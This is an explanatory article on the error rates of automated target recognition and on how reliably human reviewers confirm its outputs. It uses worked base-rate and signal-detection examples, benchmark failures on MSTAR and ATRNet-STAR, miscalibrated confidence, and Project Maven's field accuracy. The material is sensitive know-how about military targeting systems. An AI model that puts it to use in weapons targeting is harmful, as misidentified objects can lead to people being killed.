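# Error rates of automated target recognition and the reliability of human confirmation

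## How errors by the machine and by the person who checks it are measured

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in data from cameras, radars and other sensors and assigns each one to a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Engineers have worked on such tools since at least the early 1960s, when they built optical and electronic correlators that could locate one image inside a larger one. *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, listed only a few that had reached service: map-matching aids for cruise missiles, the radar of the Longbow Apache helicopter and some techniques for identifying aircraft. These all did narrow jobs. For the wider job of finding vehicles in images and classifying them, the study described ATR as an aid to human judgment, not a substitute for it. The textbook chapter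 *Definitions and Performance Measures* also describes most ATR systems as "aided" target recognition, in which the machine reduces the operator's workload and a person still takes part in the decision.

At the confirmation step, a person accepts or rejects each of the machine's identifications before force is used. The machine may fail to detect an object, or it may misidentify the object by assigning it the wrong class or allegiance. The person may accept a wrong identification (a false acceptance) or reject a right one. Any rejection of the machine's output, justified or not, is called an override. Published error figures are hard to compare because testers divide the number of mistakes by different totals. Another difficulty is that the person may make mistakes on the same objects that the machine got wrong.

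### From sensor data to a target report

Processing begins with an image and side data, which on a helicopter might include altitude, velocity, time of day, a terrain map and a laser range. A fast prescreening stage then picks out anything that differs from its surroundings. Radar systems commonly do this with a constant false alarm rate detector, and *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rule. For each cell of radar data, the detector estimates the background noise from the surrounding cells, multiplies that estimate by a scaling factor and declares a detection if the cell exceeds the product. The designer picks the scaling factor to give a desired probability of false alarm. This works only when the surrounding cells contain ordinary noise. If energy from another strong object leaks into them, the noise estimate is wrong and the actual false alarm rate differs from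 the chosen one.

A discrimination stage examines the surviving regions more closely and discards those produced by natural clutter, such as trees or rocks. A classifier then compares features of the remaining objects with a library of stored signatures. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace this three-stage layout to work at Lincoln Laboratory in 1993 (SAR is synthetic aperture radar, which forms images through cloud and at night). They also point out that early papers often used "detection" for prescreening alone, while later ones use it for prescreening and discrimination together, so the detection rates in two papers can cover different stages.

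A system might classify the same object at different levels, as a vehicle, a tracked vehicle, a tank or a T-72. Engineers use the words detection, classification, recognition and identification for increasingly specific steps, but the meanings of these words vary between programmes. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a programme on people on foot, in which "identified" meant that a person was carrying a large weapon and not a piece of lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, identification could mean establishing the person's name.

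The software outputs a target report that gives at least the object's position in the image and on a map, and one or more class labels with estimated probabilities. An operator may see only a box labeled "tank, 0.8". The software has usually computed a score for every class it can recognize but often reports only the highest, so the operator cannot tell whether the remaining 0.2 was assigned to "truck" or to something that nobody should attack. The 0.8 also depends on assumptions, commonly that all classes are equally likely beforehand and that the training images resemble the present scene. Testers have to measure separately how well the stated confidence matches how often the system is right, which is called calibration.

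### Ninety percent of what

Detection probability is the number of real targets that the system reports, divided by the number present. Testers must decide how close a reported position has to be to the true one, and they may excuse the system for missing targets that are under camouflage netting, mostly hidden or out of range. The "truth" they score against is usually an image analyst's opinion, aided by some instrument data. The ratio means little without a count of false alarms, since a system that declared a target at every pixel would detect every real target. Dougherty calls any claim that gives detections without false alarms, or the reverse, "meaningless".

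Engineers measure the false alarm rate in several ways. They can use the share of non-targets that the system reports as targets, which works well when the test consists of a fixed set of image cut-outs. In open terrain nobody knows how many non-targets there were, so engineers count false alarms per square kilometre, per image, per hour or per square degree of the sensor's view. In video, a rock mistaken for a target could count as one false alarm or as thirty a second, depending on whether each frame is counted separately. Very low rates are almost impossible to verify. *Definitions and Performance Measures* estimates that to confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to know what was actually on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

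Detection probability and false alarm rate rise and fall together because both depend on where the designer sets the threshold. Dougherty's study illustrates this with a classifier that picks out boys from a mixed group by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 3 inches selects 5 percent of the boys and no girls. Lowering it to 6 feet 1 inch selects 20 percent of the boys and 1 percent of the girls, and a threshold low enough to select 99 percent of the boys also selects 90 percent of the girls. Plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the false alarm rate that accompanies each detection probability. If the boys had come from a basketball team and the girls from a gymnastics team, the curve would have looked far better with no change in the method. ATR performance similarly depends on terrain, weather, viewing angle, sensor and target variants,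 so a ROC curve describes performance under one set of these operating conditions.

Testers measure a classifier's errors with a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes as rows and the reported classes as columns. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the probability of correct classification is their sum divided by the number of objects classified. If the only rows are "tank", "truck" and "armoured personnel carrier", every object in the test was a known target, so the matrix doesn't measure how the classifier handles other objects, such as buses or tractors. The radar algorithms that Dougherty's panel reviewed classified 85 percent of known targets correctly, but at the same setting they labelled half of the non-target objects as targets.

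An operator who has a report on the screen needs another measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the system's target reports that are correct. ATR engineers also call it report reliability. It depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. "90 percent accurate" could mean that the system finds 90 percent of targets, that 90 percent of its reports are right, that it sorts 90 percent of all objects correctly, or that it names 90 percent of known targets correctly. A system can score 90 percent on any one of these measures and very badly on another.

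### A worked example with 10,000 objects

Suppose a sensor covers 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets (a base rate of 1 percent). The machine reports 90 percent of the targets and 5 percent of everything else. That gives 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. The machine has sorted 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully claim 95 percent accuracy, although software that never reported anything would be 99 percent accurate.

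A reviewer now examines the 585 reports and accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. The accepted list holds 81 targets and 99 non-targets, so its positive predictive value is 45 percent. If the features that misled the machine also mislead the reviewer into accepting half of the false reports, the list holds 81 targets and about 248 non-targets, and its positive predictive value falls to about 25 percent.

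| | Real targets on the list | Non-targets on the list | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After a reviewer who accepts 20% of false reports | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| After a reviewer who accepts 50% of false reports | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

Before any report, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. A machine report multiplies those odds by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent). Acceptance by the reviewer multiplies them again, by 4.5 in the better case (90 divided by 20) and by 1.8 in the worse one (90 divided by 50). The base rate, which sets the starting odds, matters as much as anything the machine or the person does. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, 67 percent of the same machine's reports would be correct. If 10 were targets, less than 2 percent would be correct.

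Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do the same bookkeeping for an operator who authorises the classifications of an automated weapon. The probability that the machine labels an object a target and the person then engages it is

P × TP(machine) × TP(person) + (1 − P) × FP(machine) × FP(person)

where P is the base rate, TP is the share of targets accepted and FP the share of non-targets accepted. The person's two rates apply only to objects that the machine has already labelled as targets. FP(person) is therefore the false acceptance rate on the machine's own errors, and no general test of the reviewer's skill supplies it.

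A reviewer's error rate across all objects can be much lower than the rate on the machine's false reports. Suppose an examiner tests the weaker reviewer on all 10,000 objects, without the machine. The reviewer accepts 90 of the 100 targets, half of the 495 non-targets that mislead the machine, and 2 percent of the other 9,405 non-targets, most of which look nothing like a tank. The reviewer therefore falsely accepts about 436 of the 9,900 non-targets, or 4.4 percent, and has an overall accuracy above 95 percent. A planner who applied the 4.4 percent to the machine's 495 false reports would expect about 22 of them to get through and the final list to be 79 percent correct. The actual list is 25 percent correct. The planner treated the errors of machine and reviewer as independent when they were correlated. For 90 percent of the list to be correct, with the other figures unchanged, the reviewer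 could accept no more than 9 of the 495 false reports.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who accepts many false reports may be unable to tell them from true ones, or may simply say "yes" too readily. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every object gives the observer evidence of some strength. For non-targets the strength varies around one average and for targets around a higher one, in two overlapping bell curves, and the observer says "target" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d' (d-prime), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them; a negative c means a readiness to say yes. Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

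d' = z(TP) − z(FP)

c = −½ [z(TP) + z(FP)]

The function z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the formula for d' and expresses the cutoff as a likelihood ratio β, with ln β = c × d'. β is how many times more likely a target is than a non-target to produce the evidence at the cutoff.

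In the 10,000-object example, the machine has a d' of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. The better reviewer, judged on the machine's reports, has a d' of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. The weaker reviewer has a d' of 1.28 and a c of −0.64, and so both discriminates less well and says yes more readily. These two faults need different remedies, because instructions or penalties can move a reviewer's criterion but cannot supply evidence that is missing from the picture.

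The theory also gives a best value for the cutoff β, which is the odds against a target multiplied by how bad a false acceptance is relative to a wrongful rejection. Among the 585 reports on the reviewer's desk, the odds against are 495 to 90, or 5.5, so if the two errors are equally bad, the reviewer should demand evidence 5.5 times as likely to come from a target as from something else. The better reviewer's actual β is about 0.63, as though rejecting a real target were about nine times as bad as approving a false one. Few reviewers would choose such a ratio if asked directly, but people easily drift into one. Meyer and Kuchar cite a long run of experiments, some of them on military target detection, in which observers moved their cutoffs too little when the base rate or the stakes changed, a tendency psychologists call "sluggish beta".

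The machine and reviewer together also form a single detector with its own sensitivity. With the better reviewer, the pair accept 81 percent of targets and 1 percent of non-targets, for a d' of 3.20. With the weaker reviewer, they accept 81 percent of targets and 2.5 percent of non-targets, for a d' of 2.84, which is below the machine's own 2.93. If the bell curves are a fair description, the machine alone, with its threshold raised until it accepted the same 2.5 percent of non-targets, would still have found about 83 of the 100 targets. On this measure, the weaker reviewer did slightly worse than a stricter software setting would have, even though the review raised the positive predictive value from 15 to 25 percent.

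Meyer and Kuchar reach the same conclusion more generally. Where a person gets a yes-or-no signal from an aid and has separate information of their own, the best sensitivity the two can reach together is approximately

√(d'² person + d'² aid − 0.3 × d' person × d' aid)

Two detectors with a d' of 1 each can together reach a d' of about 1.3. If the aid's d' is 2 and the person's is 1, the best calculated joint result is 2.06, hardly more than the aid alone. These maximum values assume that the person gives the aid exactly the optimal weight. Small departures from that weight can make the pair perform worse than the better detector alone, especially when the two sensitivities differ widely.

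### Automation bias, compliance and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers divide it into errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong prompt, such as a "tank" label on a tractor, and errors of omission, in which the person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

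A reviewer who accepts a false report might have made the same mistake without the machine, so a false acceptance alone does not prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a stricter count, taken from a review by Goddard and colleagues. The experimenter records a person's own judgment, then shows the machine's answer, and counts the cases in which a wrong answer from the machine overturns a correct first judgment. This method would separate two explanations for the 248 false acceptances by the weaker reviewer above. If the reviewer accepts half of the false reports even when no label is on the screen, the images mislead both person and machine. If acceptance without the label falls to 20 percent, the label accounts for about 149 of the 248. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation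 among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This helps with errors caused by the label, but not with those caused by the images.

One also cannot apply a false acceptance rate measured with one machine to another. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of military cadets with the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

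Some deference is correct, however, because a report from a good machine is evidence. A rational observer lowers the cutoff after an alert and raises it after silence. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which person and aid both have a d' of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 when the aid gives an alert and 0.31 when it stays silent. The gap between the cutoffs with and without an alert measures how much weight the person gives the machine. Dividing the actual gap by the best possible gap measures trust. A ratio above 1 means the person trusts the machine too much, which is automation bias, and a ratio below 1 means too little trust. Calculating the ratio requires knowing the machine's error rates under the conditions of the day.

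The two cutoffs also underlie the distinction between compliance, which is acting when the machine gives an alert, and reliance, which is refraining from action when it gives none. In the worked example, compliance concerns the 585 reported objects, and reliance concerns the other 9,415, including the 10 targets that the machine missed. If the display shows only the reported objects, the reviewer must rely on the machine for the rest and cannot find those 10, however careful the review. Where software marks friendly vehicles, by contrast, an operator may take the absence of a mark as permission to fire, and the confirmation step then does not protect a friendly vehicle that the software failed to recognise.

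### The independent check

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used the term "alerted monitor" for a person who supervises a process with the help of an automatic alarm. How much the person can add depends largely on how far their information overlaps with the alarm's. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) states that two perfectly correlated sources are redundant. When the correlation is only partial, the loss is gradual. *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which the joint sensitivity of the person and the alarm fell as their information overlapped more. According to its abstract, the overlapping conditions are probably closer to real life.

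The person reviewing an ATR system's output typically sees the same sensor's view of the same moment as the software, and may see it in lower quality. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes one arrangement in which the software receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. A patch of hot ground that has the outline of an engine deck in the infrared data also has that outline on the operator's screen. A second analyst at the same screen adds another opinion based on the same evidence.

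An independent check uses evidence that the machine's identification did not rely on. A different kind of sensor is the obvious source because, as Dougherty's study points out, different objects cause false alarms in different sensors. A metal roof may look like a vehicle in a radar image but like a roof in a camera image. According to the study, sending a second, sharper sensor to a location flagged by the first was fairly easy, because little more than the coordinates had to pass between them. Automatically merging images from several sensors was harder, and in 2005 nobody had quantified the benefit. Two sensors may also be only partly independent, since a good decoy may resemble a missile launcher in both radar and visible light and so mislead both checks.

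Formal models of human control tend to assume this independence. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the machine observe uncorrelated properties of each object, such as its optical and electromagnetic signatures, and that the operator knows the machine's error rates and acts rationally on them. They measure the operator's share in the outcome as the fraction of the uncertainty about the operator's decision that remains once the machine's classification is known. Even under these favorable assumptions, that share falls below 20 percent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee the human a real part in the result, and that people contribute most when they have their own sources of information or choose actions better than the machine. However, the measure reflects the operator's influence rather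 than the correctness of the decisions, so a reviewer who decided every case at random would still have a substantial share.

The Air Force study made a bolder assumption. To estimate how fast aircraft could search an area, it divided the work into a "find" step and a "confirm" step and supposed that the confirm step rejects every false detection and accepts every true one. That sets the false acceptance rate to zero. Its equations are still useful for what they imply about time. For a single aircraft that must stop searching while it confirms, the effective search rate is

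A ÷ (1 + A × F × T)

where A is the area the sensor can cover per hour, F the number of false detections per square kilometre and T the time in hours that each confirmation takes. With the study's illustrative figure of 4,000 square kilometres an hour and one minute per confirmation, a machine that produces one false detection per hundred square kilometres leaves an effective rate of 2,400. At one false detection per square kilometre, the rate drops to about 59. A commander who will not accept the slower search has to shorten T, and moving a second sensor into position generally takes longer than another look at the picture already on the screen.

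## Laboratory benchmarks and how scores fall outside the test conditions

The error rates in the 10,000-object example were illustrative. Most measured rates come from public image sets, which let researchers compare algorithms on the same pictures. Radar researchers usually use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of radar target recognition studies still rely on it. Current classifiers correctly identify almost every MSTAR vehicle. On a newer and more varied image set, the same kinds of network correctly identify fewer than half of the vehicles, and in some cases fewer than a tenth, when the scene or viewing angle differs enough from the training images.

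### The MSTAR test

MSTAR contains 14,557 small radar images, each centred on one vehicle. The ten vehicle types are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The radar had a resolution of about 0.3 metres. The vehicles stood on grass, and most of the public images come from one location.

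The images differ mainly in the direction from which the radar looked. MSTAR covers the full circle of azimuth, the direction around the vehicle. Depression angle is how steeply the radar looks down, from 0° at the horizon to 90° straight down. In the standard test, a classifier trains on images taken at 17° and then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used 3,671 images for training and 3,203 for testing. Two degrees is a small change, and *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the imaging conditions of the two groups as similar.

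Zhou and colleagues' review of fifty years of radar ATR lists published scores on this test. A support vector machine, an older statistical method, reached 90 percent in 2001. A convolutional neural network passed 99 percent in 2016, and a method from 2025 reached 99.95 percent. On a test set of Shaya's size, that would mean about two errors, compared with about twelve for the runner-up at 99.64 percent. A difference of ten images is little basis for deciding which method an air force should buy.

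Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluation on MSTAR is approaching saturation. The dataset is small, with few vehicle types, few imaging conditions and simple scenes. They also criticise papers that use it for reporting little beyond accuracy, setting up experiments differently and seldom releasing code. Only two of the twelve methods listed in their review have code available. They judge that high scores often reflect tuning to this one dataset. MSTAR's test also doesn't measure false alarms, because it contains only known targets. However, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still describes MSTAR as a challenging benchmark for classifying vehicles.

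### Recognizing the field instead of the vehicle

A neural network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, and in MSTAR the ground around a vehicle reveals a good deal about which vehicle it is. Shaya measured how much by blanking out the central 96-by-96-pixel square of every 128-by-128-pixel image, in both training and testing, which left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, where guessing would have scored 10 percent. The same network scored 99.1 percent on complete images and 98.5 percent when it saw only a 64-pixel square around the vehicle, so it did not need the wider background to score well.

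Specialists have long known about this weakness. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods exploited ground clutter that was identical in MSTAR's training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced part of the effect to the contrast in brightness between vehicle and background, which followed much the same pattern in the training and test images of each class. When the researchers scrambled that contrast, networks relied less on the background, but large networks still picked up the texture of the ground. Nobody outside the programme can say how the patterns arose, because the relevant details of the data collection are not public.

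A network trained on empty frames has to use the background, but one trained on complete images might ignore it. Shaya cites an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier trained on complete images. When they removed the background clutter, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. When they hid the vehicle instead, it fell to 27 percent. Some of the drop after removing the background may have occurred only because the classifier had never seen such images. Moving real vehicles to a different place is a fairer test, but the MSTAR data allow little testing of this kind.

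### New scenes and steeper angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles, in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. They recorded at four depression angles, in two radar bands and four polarizations (orientations of the radio wave), and placed the vehicles off centre in the images. The advertised total of 194,324 images includes a version of each picture in each of two coordinate systems; Shaya found 97,375 images in one of them.

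They then tested ten networks, changing one condition at a time between training and test. The table gives the best score in each case, which did not always come from the same network. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (images divided at random) | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
| Polarization | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
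| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Azimuth, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0% |

Even the 96.4 percent figure is inflated, because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out, and a random division puts some of them in both the training and test sets. Scores fell similarly for detectors that had to locate the vehicle as well as name it. On a measure that combines both tasks, the best score dropped from 95.5 to 37.2 percent when the scene changed.

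Angles matter so much because a vehicle appears on radar as a scatter of bright points, where corners and flat surfaces send the signal back, with a shadow behind it. From a steeper angle, different surfaces face the radar and the shadow shortens. A new scene adds trees and buildings that hide part of the vehicle or create their own reflections.

Shaya repeated the scene test with the masks. On new scenes the network scored 22.8 percent with complete images and 30.8 percent with only a square around the vehicle, so the background had been causing errors. Trained on the background alone, the network was right 75.6 percent of the time in the scenes it had trained on and 6.9 percent elsewhere. Removing the background improved the score here, which largely settles the doubt about the MSTAR masks, but it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points that the network lost between old scenes and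 new ones. The square still contained some ground, and masking cannot restore the parts of a vehicle hidden by a tree.

Neither pretraining on radar images nor pretraining on ordinary photographs came close to solving the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and found that it used the background more than a network pretrained on photographs. When the vehicles were blanked out of MSTAR images, SARATR-X still named 79.2 percent of them correctly, against 73.3 percent for the other network, although the two had identical scores on complete images. On new scenes, SARATR-X's accuracy was 16.8 percent. Liu and colleagues ranked the same two kinds of network in the opposite order on new scenes, at 19.5 and 16.5 percent, so the ranking probably depends on the details of training.

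Another remedy is to photograph vehicles from more angles. With 230 training images per vehicle type, Shaya's network averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 percent at 30° and 26 percent at 45°. Spreading the same 230 images over two or three angles did not help. At a 15° gap, the averages were 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. More images might change this, but Shaya did not test a larger set.

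Benchmarks cover variants of a vehicle less well. Armies fit extra armour, fuel drums and new turrets. MSTAR has a harder test in which the versions of the BMP-2 and T-72 differ between the training and test images. Liu and colleagues count this among the settings where many algorithms have already reached peak performance. But most of MSTAR's public images come from one place, so the test may change the vehicle without changing the location. ATRNet-STAR tests changes in scene, angle, band and polarization, but not modified versions of the same vehicle.

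### When the sensor changes

Overall accuracy can hide a ship classifier's failure on images from a different sensor. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) sorted radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. One collection came from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, with a resolution of about 20 metres, and the other from China's Gaofen-3 satellite, at about 1.5 metres. One network trained on the Sentinel-1 images classified 64.5 percent of the Gaofen-3 ships correctly, but only because it called nearly everything a cargo ship and cargo ships made up 64.5 percent of that collection. It recognized 99.76 percent of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share correct in each class, was 33.3 percent, the same as guessing.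 The best network trained and tested on Gaofen-3 images had a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent.

When an infrared detector is tested on images from a different source than its training data, its false alarms can increase severalfold even if its detection rate stays the same. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 methods that look for targets a few pixels across and tested each on three image collections. One network, DNANet, found 91.2 percent of the targets in the IRSTD1k collection whether it had trained on IRSTD1k or on another collection, SIRST. But the area it wrongly marked as target was 13.9 pixels per million when it had trained on IRSTD1k and 66.7 when it had trained on SIRST. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, this is about one false pixel per image compared with more than four.

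The loss also depends on the direction of the move, so a developer cannot test one transfer and assume that the reverse will go the same way. On SIRST's own test images, DNANet found 96.3 percent of the targets whether it was trained on SIRST or IRSTD1k. Training on IRSTD1k slightly reduced the area of false alarms, but the areas DNANet marked matched the true targets less closely. Awais and colleagues found that networks failed less completely when moved from Gaofen-3 to Sentinel-1 images, where the best balanced accuracy was 45.6 percent, than when moved the other way.

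### The Air Force missile detector

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the best-known military example, a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program worked well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanting view. When it had to find several missiles using a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said. He was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

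In this spoken summary, General Simpson did not say how many images were used or what counted as accurate. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which lowered the accuracy. The type of missile is also uncertain, since HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes it as "surface-to-air". In 2026 Military Times presented the result as one obtained "in real conditions", but the original report describes an experiment with data from a second sensor and does not mention operational use.

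The fall in accuracy is still easy to believe. Liu and colleagues' best network dropped to 21.3 percent accuracy when only the depression angle changed, from 15° to 60°, although telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is a different task from finding missiles. The confidence figure in Simpson's account is more troubling, because an operator often has little else to judge a report by.

Suppose the 25 percent means that a quarter of the program's reports were correct. The true odds that a reported missile is real are then 1 to 3, but an operator who sees "missile, 0.9" and believes the number starts from odds of 9 to 1. If the operator is as good as the better reviewer in the earlier example, judging that the picture shows a missile multiplies the odds by 4.5. The operator should then be 60 percent sure but will feel 98 percent sure.

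The effect is worse when the operator sees no missile in the picture. The operator rejects 10 percent of true reports and 80 percent of false ones, so a rejection should divide the odds that the report is true by 8. Starting from odds of 9 to 1, the operator still puts the chance that it is true at 53 percent and might reasonably defer to the machine, but the correct figure is 4 percent. An inflated score can thus lead a careful and rational person to approve a report that they had correctly judged false from the picture. A commander who sends only low-scoring reports for human review makes a related mistake, because wrong reports with high scores then go unreviewed.

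### Confidence on unfamiliar objects

If a program's scores are consistently too high, engineers can rescale them. For example, if reports marked 0.9 are right a quarter of the time, the screen can show 0.25 instead. Rescaling requires labelled images from the new conditions, and the program usually failed because those were scarce. It also keeps the reports in the same order, so it cannot help an operator pick out the wrong reports if they score as high as the right ones. Research published since 2021 suggests that they often do.

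Shaya's experiment on gaps in a reference library shows one way this could happen. An air force might have images of 30 vehicle types from the angle at which its aircraft will view them, but images of ten other types only from a shallower angle. Shaya simulated this with the ATRNet-STAR vehicles, rotating the groups so that each of the 40 types took a turn among the ten. With a 45° gap between the two angles, the network correctly identified 68.6 percent of the well-covered vehicles and 9.0 percent of the poorly covered ones. It misidentified 89.5 percent of the poorly covered vehicles as one of the well-covered types.

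If the network had been trained on no images from the steeper angle, it would have named 22.4 percent of the vehicles correctly. Adding steep-angle images of most vehicles therefore made it less accurate on the rest. Shaya attributes this to the network treating the general look of a steep-angle image as evidence for one of the 30 types it had been trained on from that angle. When the gap between angles was only 15°, accuracy fell slightly, from 71.0 to 68.6 percent. Shaya calls the wrong answers "confident", but the experiment recorded only which vehicle the network named, not how high it scored the answer.

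Awais and colleagues left one of three ship classes out of training, then showed the networks all three to test whether the unfamiliar ships received lower confidence scores. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship gets a lower score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 percent is chance level. Repeating this for each class in two collections gave six cases. The ordinary confidence score did best on Sentinel-1 fishing vessels, at 75 percent. In three of the six cases, even the best network scored below 50 percent, meaning it tended to be more confident about unfamiliar ships than familiar ones.

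Alternatives to the ordinary score gave mixed results. One common technique runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks whether the answers vary. It stayed between 49 and 52 percent, perhaps because the researchers could switch off parts only in the small final stage of each network. Measuring how far an image lies from the training examples worked much better for some ships. It reached 88 percent for tankers in the Gaofen-3 images, but only 48 percent for tankers in the Sentinel-1 images. This distance measure was also poor at catching mix-ups between familiar classes, so a system that relied on it would need another warning for those.

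A warning can also go off too often. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applied a distance test to networks that, on average, classified both simulated and measured images of military vehicles very well. The researchers set the test to flag about 1 percent of images like those in its reference set. With one of the networks, it flagged between 25 and 30 percent of 1,345 measured MSTAR images. On a set of simulated images, it flagged from about 45 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on which trained copy of the network was used. An operator who had to examine each flagged image would spend much of that time checking identifications that were already correct.

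None of these experiments measured calibration directly, but they give reason to doubt high scores on unfamiliar objects. Shaya proposes a warning that does not depend on the network's scores. The aircraft's systems record each image's viewing angle, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This rule would have caught the change of viewing angle in Simpson's test, but it would not detect a new scene or a vehicle missing from the library.

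## Project Maven's reported accuracy in the field

The US military started Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video with software, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Its models now supply data to Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that every US combatant command uses and that supported the 2026 war against Iran. Published accuracy figures for the models range from below 10 percent to about 70 percent, and they drop in unfamiliar terrain, much as laboratory scores do. Nearly all of these figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on more than 200 interviews. Reviewers have repeated her figures, mostly without saying how many images were tested or what counted as a correct answer.

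### From a detection to a rocket

Maven's computer vision is a form of ATR. Training a single model might take 10,000 labelled images, according to The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The software shows its detections on a map. In the version that *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes, yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places the military must not strike.

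According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), the software highlights images and intelligence analysts review them. Decision-makers then choose targets, the chain of command approves a strike, and the request goes to a firing unit. People therefore decide at least twice, first what the object is and then whether to attack it. The second decision is an independent check on the first only if it is based on different evidence.

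In 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested AI targeting with a live weapon at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, according to a 2024 Bloomberg article whose opening OODA Loop reproduces. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they did, the system instructed a HIMARS rocket launcher to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank. According to Bloomberg, American soldiers had never before hit a target that AI software had found and classified for them.

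Accounts of the exercise differ in detail. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an inflatable tank standing in the open and dates the first trial to late 2020, and C4ISRNET adds that the data went to a Marine missile system. In both accounts, the soldiers approved a correct identification of a practice target on their own training grounds. The exercise showed that the software, the soldiers and the launcher could work together, but it could not measure how often soldiers would approve a wrong identification, because the software did not give them one.

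### The published figures

Maven's first field trial took place in Somalia at the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Some models labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the following year, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

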